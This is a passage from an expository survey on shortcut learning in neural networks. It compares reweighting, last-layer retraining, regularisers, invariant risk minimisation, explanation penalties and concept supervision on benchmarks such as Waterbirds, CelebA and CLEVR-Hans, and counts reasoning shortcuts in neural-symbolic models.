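All of these methods need to know the group of every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced that knowledge with a network's own mistakes. Their method trains a standard network for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong into an error set E. It then trains a second network with those examples counted λ times:

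λ · Σ_{i in E} lossᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} lossᵢ

The length of the first training run matters because a network that has memorised the exceptions makes no mistakes on them. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the data worked better than shorter or longer training.

The published figures imply that the error set on Waterbirds held roughly 260 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and about 70 landbirds on water. More than half were waterbirds on water, which follow the shortcut. These images were still useful because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training set. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

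When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed (86.0%). So the method seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and the particular images the first network misclassified don't matter much. With λ = 50, for example, the share of waterbirds on land in the weighted training set would rise from about 1% to about 14%.

Mislabelled images end up in the error set too, and extra weight on them does harm. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using mistakes at all. They build a reference set from validation images with known groups, giving the rare groups most of the weight. Optimal transport, a way of computing the cheapest rearrangement of one set of points into another, then yields a score fᵢ for each training image.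 The score measures how much more the rearrangement would cost if that image counted for more. The weights are

wᵢ ∝ exp(−fᵢ/τ)

so an image whose score is lower by τ counts 2.7 times as much. Images may only match others with the same label, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird tends to lie far from the reference waterbirds and gets a low weight. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, including when the wrong labels are concentrated in the rare groups. Their validation set does have to have correct labels as well as known groups.

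### Core features the network already has

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether the layers before the last one need correcting. A network with standard training on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When they tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background, it scored 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It could therefore recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut. Its output for a full image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so the background could outweigh the bird.

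The remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps all of the trained network except its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues replace that layer with a logistic regression trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds this set has about 500 images, fewer than the network's 2,048 features, so they penalise the absolute values of the weights to drop irrelevant features and average ten fits on different balanced subsets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on both.

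Most of the useful features for Waterbirds probably came from ImageNet, on which the network had first trained, rather than from the biased data. ImageNet features with no training on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while a network trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9%. The CelebA result is better evidence for the claim, because a network trained from scratch on those faces still went from 39.8% to 85.0%.

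Retraining only the last layer is sometimes not enough. Doing so on repainted ImageNet photographs raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

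In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer gives a large improvement over standard training if the held-out set has better group balance than the training set, and no improvement if the balance is the same. Some researchers had previously found that retraining helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that this was because training squeezes the features of each class together and fresh data undoes it, but their measurements didn't support this explanation.

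Methods that appear not to need group labels can balance the groups indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer with weights proportional to exp(−γp), adjusted for class size. Here p is the original network's probability for the correct class. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Examples where the shortcut fails are over-represented among those with low p, so AFR shifts the mix of groups much as Just Train Twice does.

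### How large are the gains?

The original papers report large gains. With equal tuning, Idrissi and colleagues found much smaller ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy from both:

| Method | Waterbirds, original | CelebA, original | Waterbirds, equal tuning | CelebA, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighted groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 84.3% |
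| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Discarding to equal groups | – | – | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | – | – |

The first three original rows come from Sagawa and colleagues. Their figures for standard training use ordinary settings, and more tuning raised them only to 63.7% and 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and got far better results from standard training, within four points of the best method on Waterbirds and about seven on CelebA. Repeated runs of one method can differ by several points, so most of the ranking on Waterbirds is uncertain. The advantage of using group labels on CelebA looks more reliable.

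These results are old and come from old networks, but the two datasets and some of the methods are still in use. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares its method with Group DRO and resampling on both datasets. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied Group DRO to the last layer alone and got 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, far below the published figures. Its features came from a deliberately simple training setup and its test images were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the published figures depend on much more than the Group DRO objective. DFR was less sensitive to the training setup in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, scoring between 88% and 93% on Waterbirds with eight different settings for the original network.

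In medical imaging, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, oversampled rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder, such as fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex. The best models combined this rebalancing with a training objective that separates the two kinds of information inside the network, and they did better than rebalancing alone. (Larger comparisons, across more datasets and kinds of shortcut, come later.)

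### The labels that remain necessary

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training examples, but someone still has to choose its settings, including λ and the length of the first training. Liu and colleagues chose them by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, which is lower than with standard training.

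Idrissi and colleagues found the same for every method they tested, with average losses of 10 to 24 points. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend that anyone with a validation set that has group labels use it to improve the model as well as to choose the settings.

The labelled validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The harder requirement is that someone must already suspect that the model relies on the background, because otherwise they wouldn't know to label it.

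In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) reduce the labelling further and don't retrain the classifier. A single unit in a network often responds to both core and spurious features, so switching it off would remove both. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts these mixed signals into the activity of a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the original signals from them. Its training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the units' total activity. Ideally, each of these units responds to one recognisable feature.

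The repair has three steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the signals that enter the classifier's last layer.
2. On the labelled images, compute the correlation between each unit's activity and the presence of the spurious feature.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstruct the signals and pass them to the unchanged last layer.

The version with 50 labels used 25 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on water and 25 of waterbirds on land. Because all 50 images show the same kind of bird, a unit that only distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds can't correlate with the background just because bird type and background are correlated in training.

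With these labels, a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 33.5% to 74.3% on ISIC, a collection of skin images where coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases and almost none of the malignant ones. DFR, with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, reached 78.4% on Waterbirds and 20.6% on ISIC.

The ISIC result is impressive, but the difference on Waterbirds may be due to chance, because the test set had only 100 images per group. How well the method works also depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older network, it raised the Waterbirds score from 20.2% to 45.6%, while DFR reached 58.4%. The experiments used a balanced validation set with 200 labelled images per group, so the method may need more than 50 labels. Ahsan and colleagues argue that users won't need such a set to choose how many units to switch off, because accuracy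 hardly changed until more than 70% were off.

### When the shortcut never fails

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no rare cases to upweight. Group DRO has only two groups, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves no images because the smallest groups are empty. Just Train Twice can still collect misclassified images, but none of them will show a waterbird on land.

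In the two-feature example, c and s now both equal y throughout the training data. The maximum-margin solution has the score 0.1c + 0.9s, however the examples are weighted, and it gets every new exception wrong. Adding a few examples in which c and s disagree would be enough to restore the solution that uses c alone.

A network may learn the relevant features even when its training data contains no exceptions. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all 240 exceptions from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, but the network was still 94% accurate on birds shown against grey. In another experiment, they trained the network without exceptions, then retrained its last layer on a balanced set that included them, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. Retraining the last layer also raised accuracy from 0% to 77.3% for a small network trained from scratch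 on digits whose colour always matched the label, compared with 94.5% for one trained on digits with unrelated colours.

A large enough difference in difficulty can prevent the network from learning the core feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues joined easy digits to pictures of cars and trucks, as in the work on simplicity bias. When the digits and vehicles were perfectly correlated, retraining the last layer gave about the same low accuracy on the vehicles as it did for a network trained only on the digits, which scored 61.4% where guessing gives 50%. When the correlation was 99%, retraining gave high accuracy. A small share of exceptions in the original training data can therefore make a large difference, even if the network seems to ignore them.

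A neural-symbolic model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa still takes the correct actions, so there are also no errors to upweight. Extra weight could help correct wrong concepts only if the data contain a combination that rules them out, such as 5 + 3 in digit addition, and the model hasn't fitted it because it is so rare.

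## Do penalties on the model stop it from using shortcuts?

A penalty, or *regulariser*, is an extra term in the training loss that makes some solutions more expensive than others. Training then minimises

average loss + λ · penalty

where λ sets the penalty's strength. The training examples and their weights stay the same. The hope is that, of all the solutions that fit the data, the cheapest one uses the core features. Whether it does depends on what the penalty acts on and on what the designers already know about the shortcut.

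| The penalty acts on | It discourages | Designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Large weights | Nothing, or a list of trusted features |
| Output scores | Very confident answers | Nothing |
| Differences between environments | Features whose link to the label varies | Data divided by source |
| Internal features | Information about the spurious feature | Labels for the spurious feature |
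| Explanations | Reliance on marked parts of the input | The marks |

### Weights

The most common penalty, L2 or weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights. On Waterbirds, a strong L2 penalty improved worst-group performance with Group DRO but reduced it with standard training. Hong and colleagues (2025) study when such penalties remove a shortcut if designers know some but not all of the core features.

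Their model predicts a number Y from three kinds of feature. The known concepts C are core features that the designers have named. The unknown concepts U are core features that nobody has named, and S are shortcuts. A pretrained network supplies U and S mixed together, so nobody can separate them in advance. The prediction is a weighted sum:

Ŷ = b_C · C + b_U · U + b_S · S

The study compares four penalties:

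- L1: Σ|b| over U and S
- L2: Σb² over U and S
- EYE ("expert yielded estimates"): T + √(T² + Σb_C²), where T is the L1 penalty above
- Causal effect: Σλᵢbᵢ² over all features, where λᵢ is 1 divided by the estimated effect of feature i on Y

A small example shows how L1 and L2 penalties can fail. Suppose the shortcut S is an exact copy of the core feature U in the training data, and the correct weight on U is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. The L2 penalty is lowest when each weight is 0.5, so the model relies on the shortcut for half of its answer. The L1 penalty is 1 however the weight is divided, so it doesn't favour the core feature either. If S has twice the scale of U, a weight of 0.5 on S alone fits the data, and the L1 penalty is lowest when the model uses only the shortcut.

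More generally, let S = δ_C·C + δ_U·U, and let β be the correct weight on U. With a weak L2 penalty that leaves the weights on C free, the shortcut ends up with the weight

b_S = δ_U·β / (1 + δ_U²)

This is zero only if the shortcut has no overlap with the unknown core features (or those features don't matter).

The synthetic experiments fit this calculation. Hong and colleagues generated Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ and built three shortcuts, each of which became random noise in the test data. When the shortcut was a mixture of C₁ and C₂, all the penalties worked. When it was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, the L1, L2 and EYE penalties increased the model's reliance on it. Using U₁ and U₂ directly takes weights that total 3, but the shortcut, scaled to unit variance, can replace both with a weight of 2.29 and so incurs a smaller L1 penalty. The same three penalties also failed when the shortcut was Y plus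 noise.

In another experiment they varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with U. The table gives the mean squared error on test data:

| Correlation of S with U in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.0002 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.0002 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.0002 |

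At a correlation of 0.41, the L2 penalty made test error six times as large as it was with no penalty. Training error was almost zero throughout, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

These results conflict with one of the study's propositions, which states that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. The proof only shows that L2 shrinks certain combinations of U and S, and the weight on S itself can still grow. In the exact-copy example, the shortcut weight rises from 0 to 0.5 in a model that starts with all its weight on U.

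The causal effect penalty did well because the researchers set the effects by hand. They gave the shortcut an effect of 0.001 and every other feature an effect of 1, which penalises the shortcut 1,000 times as heavily. This tests the penalty fairly but not the whole method, because in practice someone would have to estimate the effects, and a bad estimate could give the shortcut too small a penalty.

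Penalties can also suppress core features. L1 and EYE pushed the weights on unknown core features close to zero when those features overlapped with the shortcut, but rarely suppressed known concepts. On MultiNLI, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but also worsened predictions. Shortcuts built from the answer were hard to remove in a task about the length of intensive-care stays.

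The penalties worked better on Colored MNIST, where results improved greatly as the penalty strength rose from 0.001 to 0.1. But the known concepts in that test came from a network trained on digits with random colours, so the model already had clean features to use. The penalties failed when Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a neural network, even for the shortcut that overlapped only with known concepts.

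### Output scores

*Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the output scores ŷ:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ ŷᵢ²

Here mᵢ is the margin. Labels are ±1, so the penalty on each example is (λ/2)·mᵢ². With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6 and rises again beyond that. Training therefore pulls every example towards the same margin. If the background gives some pictures a larger margin than others, the network can lower its loss by using other features to even out the margins.

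This penalty restored the curved boundary on the two interlocking classes of points, where weight decay and dropout could not help. It can't help in the two-feature example if the shortcut never fails, because all the margins are then already equal. The model still learns a score proportional to 0.1c + 0.9s.

In classifying celebrities' hair colour, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, but it needs group labels. The penalty used here was a modified version, (λ/2)·(ŷ − γ)², with separate values of λ and γ for each class. Part of the gain may come from these extra settings, which can also compensate for blond hair being rare. For Colored MNIST, the researchers acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test environment.

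### Differences between environments

An *environment* is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as the photographs from one farm. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) in 2019. It looks for features Φ such that one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty:

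Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ now stands for the model's output score, and w is a single number that multiplies all the scores. If scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative isn't zero and the penalty is positive.

Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. For a model that uses only the shortcut, the best score is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the second. No single score is best in both, so the model incurs a penalty. If a model instead uses only a core feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments, its best score is 1.39 in each, and it incurs no penalty. On Colored MNIST, with two training environments that differed in how often the colour matched the label, IRM reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 23.7%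 for standard training. The IRM model also performed at chance on coloured images without digits, which suggests that it did not rely on colour.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) made the main theoretical case against the method in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They argue that several spurious features can vary between environments while some combination of them stays constant. Suppose grass and fences are two equally noisy features. For cows, their average values are 3 and 1 at one farm, and 1 and 3 at another, with the signs reversed for other animals. Each feature alone would incur a penalty, but their sum averages 4 for cows at both farms and passes as invariant. If a third farm with averages of 1 and 1 were added, the sum would vary too and incur a penalty.

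With d spurious features, a combination like this generally exists whenever there are d environments or fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with unlimited data, the best solution under IRM uses only core features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. With too few environments, a solution that uses only spurious features can even make fewer training errors than the intended rule. Photographs have many spurious features, but few datasets have more than a handful of environments.

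Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that follows the intended rule near the training environments and behaves like a model from standard training everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features, so IRM barely distinguishes it from the intended solution. In a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations reverse, it can get almost every prediction wrong. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent tends to find it.

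*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the simplified penalty can miss the right invariance even on very simple problems, and that the resulting model can then generalise worse than one trained in the standard way. It also finds that the method is extremely fragile to sampling. A large network that fits every example can make the penalty almost zero whichever feature it relies on, because an example with a margin of 10 contributes only 10/(1 + e^10) ≈ 0.0005 to the derivative.

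A model trained with a penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by learning nothing. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of optimising IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in all three classification tasks. That is ln 2, the loss of a model that predicts 50% for every input, which makes it perfectly invariant but useless. A different optimisation method reduced the test loss on one version of Colored MNIST to 0.47, and the paper's own variant of IRM reached 0.29, compared with 0.73 for standard training.

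Some researchers accept the criticism and change the method. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that invariance alone is not enough for linear classification, even with limits on how the data may shift. Adding an *information bottleneck*, which restricts how much information the features carry, fixes key failures when the core features fully determine the label.

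*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed. In each round, the algorithm takes a few new environments and keeps only the combinations of features whose distribution, given the label, matches across them. A spurious combination that happens to match in one round is unlikely to match in the next. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, whereas IRM needs more environments than spurious features under the same model of the data. The proof assumes unlimited data and core features whose distribution, given the label, is the same in every environment.

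Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) defend the original method, IRM, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They tested it on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, with shortcuts that arose from the label, from a hidden common cause, or from biased selection of the examples. To create a shortcut from the label, for instance, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, then reversed the link in the test data. IRM beat standard training out-of-distribution in all nine combinations of text type and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but did worse in-distribution by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

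This result doesn't refute the theory, because the only trainable part was one linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and the researchers had built two environments to expose one known shortcut. That setup is close to the case where Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM works. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier tests in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural text genres, and more when researchers had built them around a known bias. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes a method that learns which environments to train on, which also improved results on Colored MNIST. So IRM does not need a label for the shortcut on each example, but someone usually has to know enough about the shortcut to divide the data well.

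### Internal features

If designers do have labels for the spurious feature, they can try to remove it from the network's internal features. Müller and Berens describe several ways of doing this. In *adversarial training*, a second classifier tries to predict the spurious feature from the internal features z, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail:

loss(label from z) − λ · loss(spurious feature from z)

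Other methods split the internal features into z₁, which predicts the label, and z₂, which predicts the spurious feature, and penalise any dependence between the two. *Distance correlation* measures whether examples that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂:

dCor = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂))

To compute dCov, one takes the distances between all pairs of examples in each part, centres them, multiplies the matching entries, and takes the square root of the average. *Mutual information* measures how far the joint distribution is from what it would be if the parts were independent:

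MI = KL( P(z₁, z₂) ‖ P(z₁)·P(z₂) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In principle, both measures are zero exactly when z₁ and z₂ are independent. But an extra network estimates a lower bound on mutual information, so a low estimate may only mean that the network missed the dependence.

When the label and the spurious feature are correlated in the training data, neither z₁ nor z can both predict the label perfectly and be independent of the spurious feature. Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds and the background matches the bird 95% of the time. Features that identify the bird perfectly then also carry about 0.71 bits of information about the background, of a possible 1 bit. A strong independence penalty therefore damages the core features as well. Balancing the groups removes this conflict, because the type of bird then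 gives no information about the background. This may be why the best models in the medical-imaging comparison combined balancing with an independence penalty.

### Explanations

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of an input that should not matter. Their penalty is

λ · Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ )²

where A_nd is 1 if somebody has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would change the answer, so the penalty discourages sensitivity to the marked pixels.

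In one test of the penalty, each MNIST image had a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. Without the penalty, a small network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in testing, compared with 96% on ordinary MNIST. When the patches were marked so that the penalty applied to them, test accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

The marks do not have to cover the whole dataset. On artificial coloured images that two rules classified equally well, marking about 5% of the examples was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Marking 0.2% (50 images) was enough when every training batch included marked images. When no marks are available, Ross and colleagues train a model, mark whatever it relied on most, and train another. On the images with grey patches, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, but an expert still has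 to judge which of the resulting models is right for the right reasons.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ because the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equal. They found that being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

Marking pixels works when the shortcut has its own place in the image, but the colour and shape of a coloured digit occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) shows a network that misreads a 0 as a 9 because of the digit's colour. The explanation correctly highlights the digit, so a person has nothing to correct.

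### Correcting which concepts a model uses

Stammer and colleagues therefore applied the corrections to concepts instead of pixels. They built CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In its three-class version, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in testing. The second class contains a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training but may be rubber in testing. The third class has no shortcut. A seven-class version has four classes with shortcuts.

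Their model first lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network then predicts the class from this list, so the rules are learned and not written in advance. An explanation gives each attribute of each object an importance ê, and the penalty compares it with the importance A that a user says it should have:

λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − ê_id)²

The shortcut still holds in the table's validation data but not in its test data. The ordinary network received corrections as masks showing the relevant objects.

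| Model | Validation, 3 classes | Test, 3 classes | Validation, 7 classes | Test, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, corrected | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neural-symbolic | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neural-symbolic, corrected | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Training the ordinary network to focus on the right part of the image barely helped with three classes, because it already focused on the cube and needed to ignore the cube's colour. Correcting the concepts helped, but these corrections were very informative because Stammer and colleagues simulated a user who knew the true class rules and marked the relevant attributes for every image.

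They also tried a correction that takes much less effort, a single instruction never to use the colour grey, which they applied with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.5% on the first class, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% over all three classes. The averages imply that the instruction lowered accuracy on the other two classes from about 96% to 83%, although results varied widely between runs.

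These penalties fix reliance on the wrong feature, but they assume that the concepts are correct. Stammer and colleagues pretrained the part of the model that lists the objects, using labels for every attribute. When they gave the second network the true attributes instead of the predicted ones, the corrected model became nearly perfect on the test data, so even the small errors left in the predicted attributes had lowered its accuracy.

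An accurate correction can do harm when the extractor has learned badly wrong concepts. If it has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", an instruction to ignore red lights teaches the model to ignore pedestrians. An explanation that also highlights the object behind each concept might reveal the swap, since the user would see a person labelled "red light". Fixing the swap would then require correcting the extractor, with concept labels or with penalties on the concepts themselves, such as the entropy and reconstruction terms discussed in the next section.

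## How can reasoning shortcuts be ruled out?

A remedy for reasoning shortcuts has to penalize wrong concepts in training, even when they lead to the right labels. In terms of the counting theorem, it has to reduce the number of maps from true to predicted concepts that fit the training data, ideally leaving only the intended one. Adding examples with new combinations of concepts can do this, as 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 did for digit addition. The alternatives are to change the rules, the training objective or the extractor's architecture.

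The digit example makes it possible to compare them. The training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one digit reader looks at each image separately, so 60 maps fit. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those two sums:

| Added requirement | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits get different readings | 36 |
| The model must also say whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
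| The model must also give the product | 4 |
| Both the comparison and the product | 1 |
| A concept label for the digit 4 | 6 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 2 | 1 |

### Adding rules

The overview by Marconato and colleagues suggests a rule for the driving example that a red light and a green light cannot both be on. Suppose the car may go only if there is a green light and neither a red light nor a pedestrian. If a pedestrian is crossing in front of a green light, an extractor that mistakes the pedestrian for a red light will output both a red and a green light, which the rule forbids.

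The new rule removes many shortcuts but leaves thousands. Real traffic can present six combinations of the three concepts, and five of them mean "stop". Without the new rule, the extractor can output any of seven concept vectors in each of those five situations, so 7⁵ = 16,807 maps fit the labels. The new rule forbids two of the seven vectors, which leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 maps. An extractor that can learn any map can avoid the contradiction by not outputting "green light" when there is a pedestrian. A separate detector that sees only the traffic light can't do this, because it must detect green lights to classify the images labelled "go" correctly.

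Adding rules requires no annotation, but someone has to find a true rule that separates the confused concepts, and one may not exist. Digit addition has no such rule, because changing which digits add up to 9 would make it a different operation.

Takemura and colleagues automate part of the search with a procedure that finds a shortcut, picks a digit that the shortcut maps to the wrong value, adds a constraint that forces that digit to be read correctly, and repeats. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so k shortcuts take at most k rounds. The procedure may add more constraints than necessary, and they prove that finding the smallest sufficient set from a list of candidates is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A constraint like "pictures of a 4 mean 4" also amounts to a concept label, because somebody has to identify which pictures show a 4.

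The number of constraints needed depends on how the shortcuts are related. In the earlier three-symbol cycle, fixing one symbol fixes the other two. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 share no digits, so each needs its own constraint.

Takemura and colleagues study such relations through symmetries, relabellings of the concept values that turn every solution into another solution. Their definition assumes that all concepts share one set of values, as digits do. Xu (2026) shows in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this assumption can mislead when a scene has colours, shapes and materials. On CLE4EVR, a task with computer-generated objects, padding the sets of values to equal size made 90.91% of pairs of solutions look unrelated by any symmetry. When each attribute could have its own relabelling, the figure was 0%. Anyone using symmetries to decide where constraints are needed should therefore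 treat each kind of concept separately.

### Training on several tasks at once

Adding a second task can rule out reasoning shortcuts that an extra rule cannot. If both tasks share one extractor, the only maps left are those that give the right labels for both. This is logically equivalent to a single task that joins the two sets of rules with "and".

In the earlier ambulance example, suppose each dashcam image has two labels, one for what an ordinary car should do and one for what an ambulance in an emergency should do. An image with only a red light is labeled "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, and the extractor can only get both labels right by reporting a red light alone. An image with a pedestrian is labeled "stop" for both vehicles, with or without a red light, so the extractor must report the pedestrian but may add or omit the red light in each case. That leaves 2 × 2 =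 4 of the 27 maps. None of them swaps pedestrians and red lights. They differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is on the road, which doesn't affect what either vehicle should do.

A second task helps only if it adds information to the first. Predicting whether the sum of two digits is even adds none, because the sum already determines it. Predicting whether the first digit is larger rules out half of the readings for each pair and leaves 5 × 3 = 15 maps. In one of these, 4 is read as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

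The product is more informative. Two digits with sum s and product p are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, so the labels determine which two digits are present but not which image shows which. A sum of 9 and a product of 20 mean a 4 and a 5, and a sum of 5 and a product of 6 mean a 2 and a 3, each in either order. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps, because the network can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, although according to the overview the sum and product together leave only the intended map. Adding the comparison rules out both swaps. So does adding a pair of images showing 5 and 3, with its sum and product, because the digit it shares with the first pair must then be the 5.

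A product on its own is a weaker label because, when the product and one digit are both 0, the other digit can be any digit. In Xu's experiments on arithmetic with handwritten digits, all 94 shortcuts occurred where the product was zero.

This approach requires a label for every task, ideally on the same images. It may also be hard to think of a natural second task that separates the confused concepts. For example, few people would have a reason to record what an ambulance should do at every junction.

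### Labelling the concepts

Concept supervision attacks the problem directly by adding the error on annotated concepts to the training loss:

label loss + λ · average of −log P(g | x)

Here g is the annotated concept vector for the image x, the average is over the annotated images, and λ sets the weight of the annotations. A map that assigns the wrong value to an annotated concept can no longer reach the lowest loss.

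Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, work out how many maps survive when the extractor can learn any map and the data contain every combination of concepts. Let M_y be the number of concept vectors that lead to the label y, and a_y the number of these for which there are annotations. The totals are:

- with concept annotations: Π_y M_y^(M_y − a_y)
- if different concept vectors must also stay different: Π_y (M_y − a_y)!

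In the driving example with two concepts, "stop" has three concept vectors and "go" has one, so only "stop" matters:

| "Stop" situations with annotations | Annotations only | Annotations, and situations kept distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Without the requirement to keep situations distinct, every ambiguous situation needs annotation. The requirement saves only one annotation per label, because the last situation must take the one remaining concept vector. The number of situations to annotate therefore grows in proportion to the number of concept combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts. BDD-OIA has more than two million combinations, which is too many to annotate.

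The worst case assumes an extractor that can treat each combination separately. In the digit example, a reader that processes one image at a time instead applies what it learns about a 4 to every sum that contains a 4. A label for 4 also determines 5 through the sum, which leaves six ways to read 3 and 2. Adding a label for 2 then determines how both are read.

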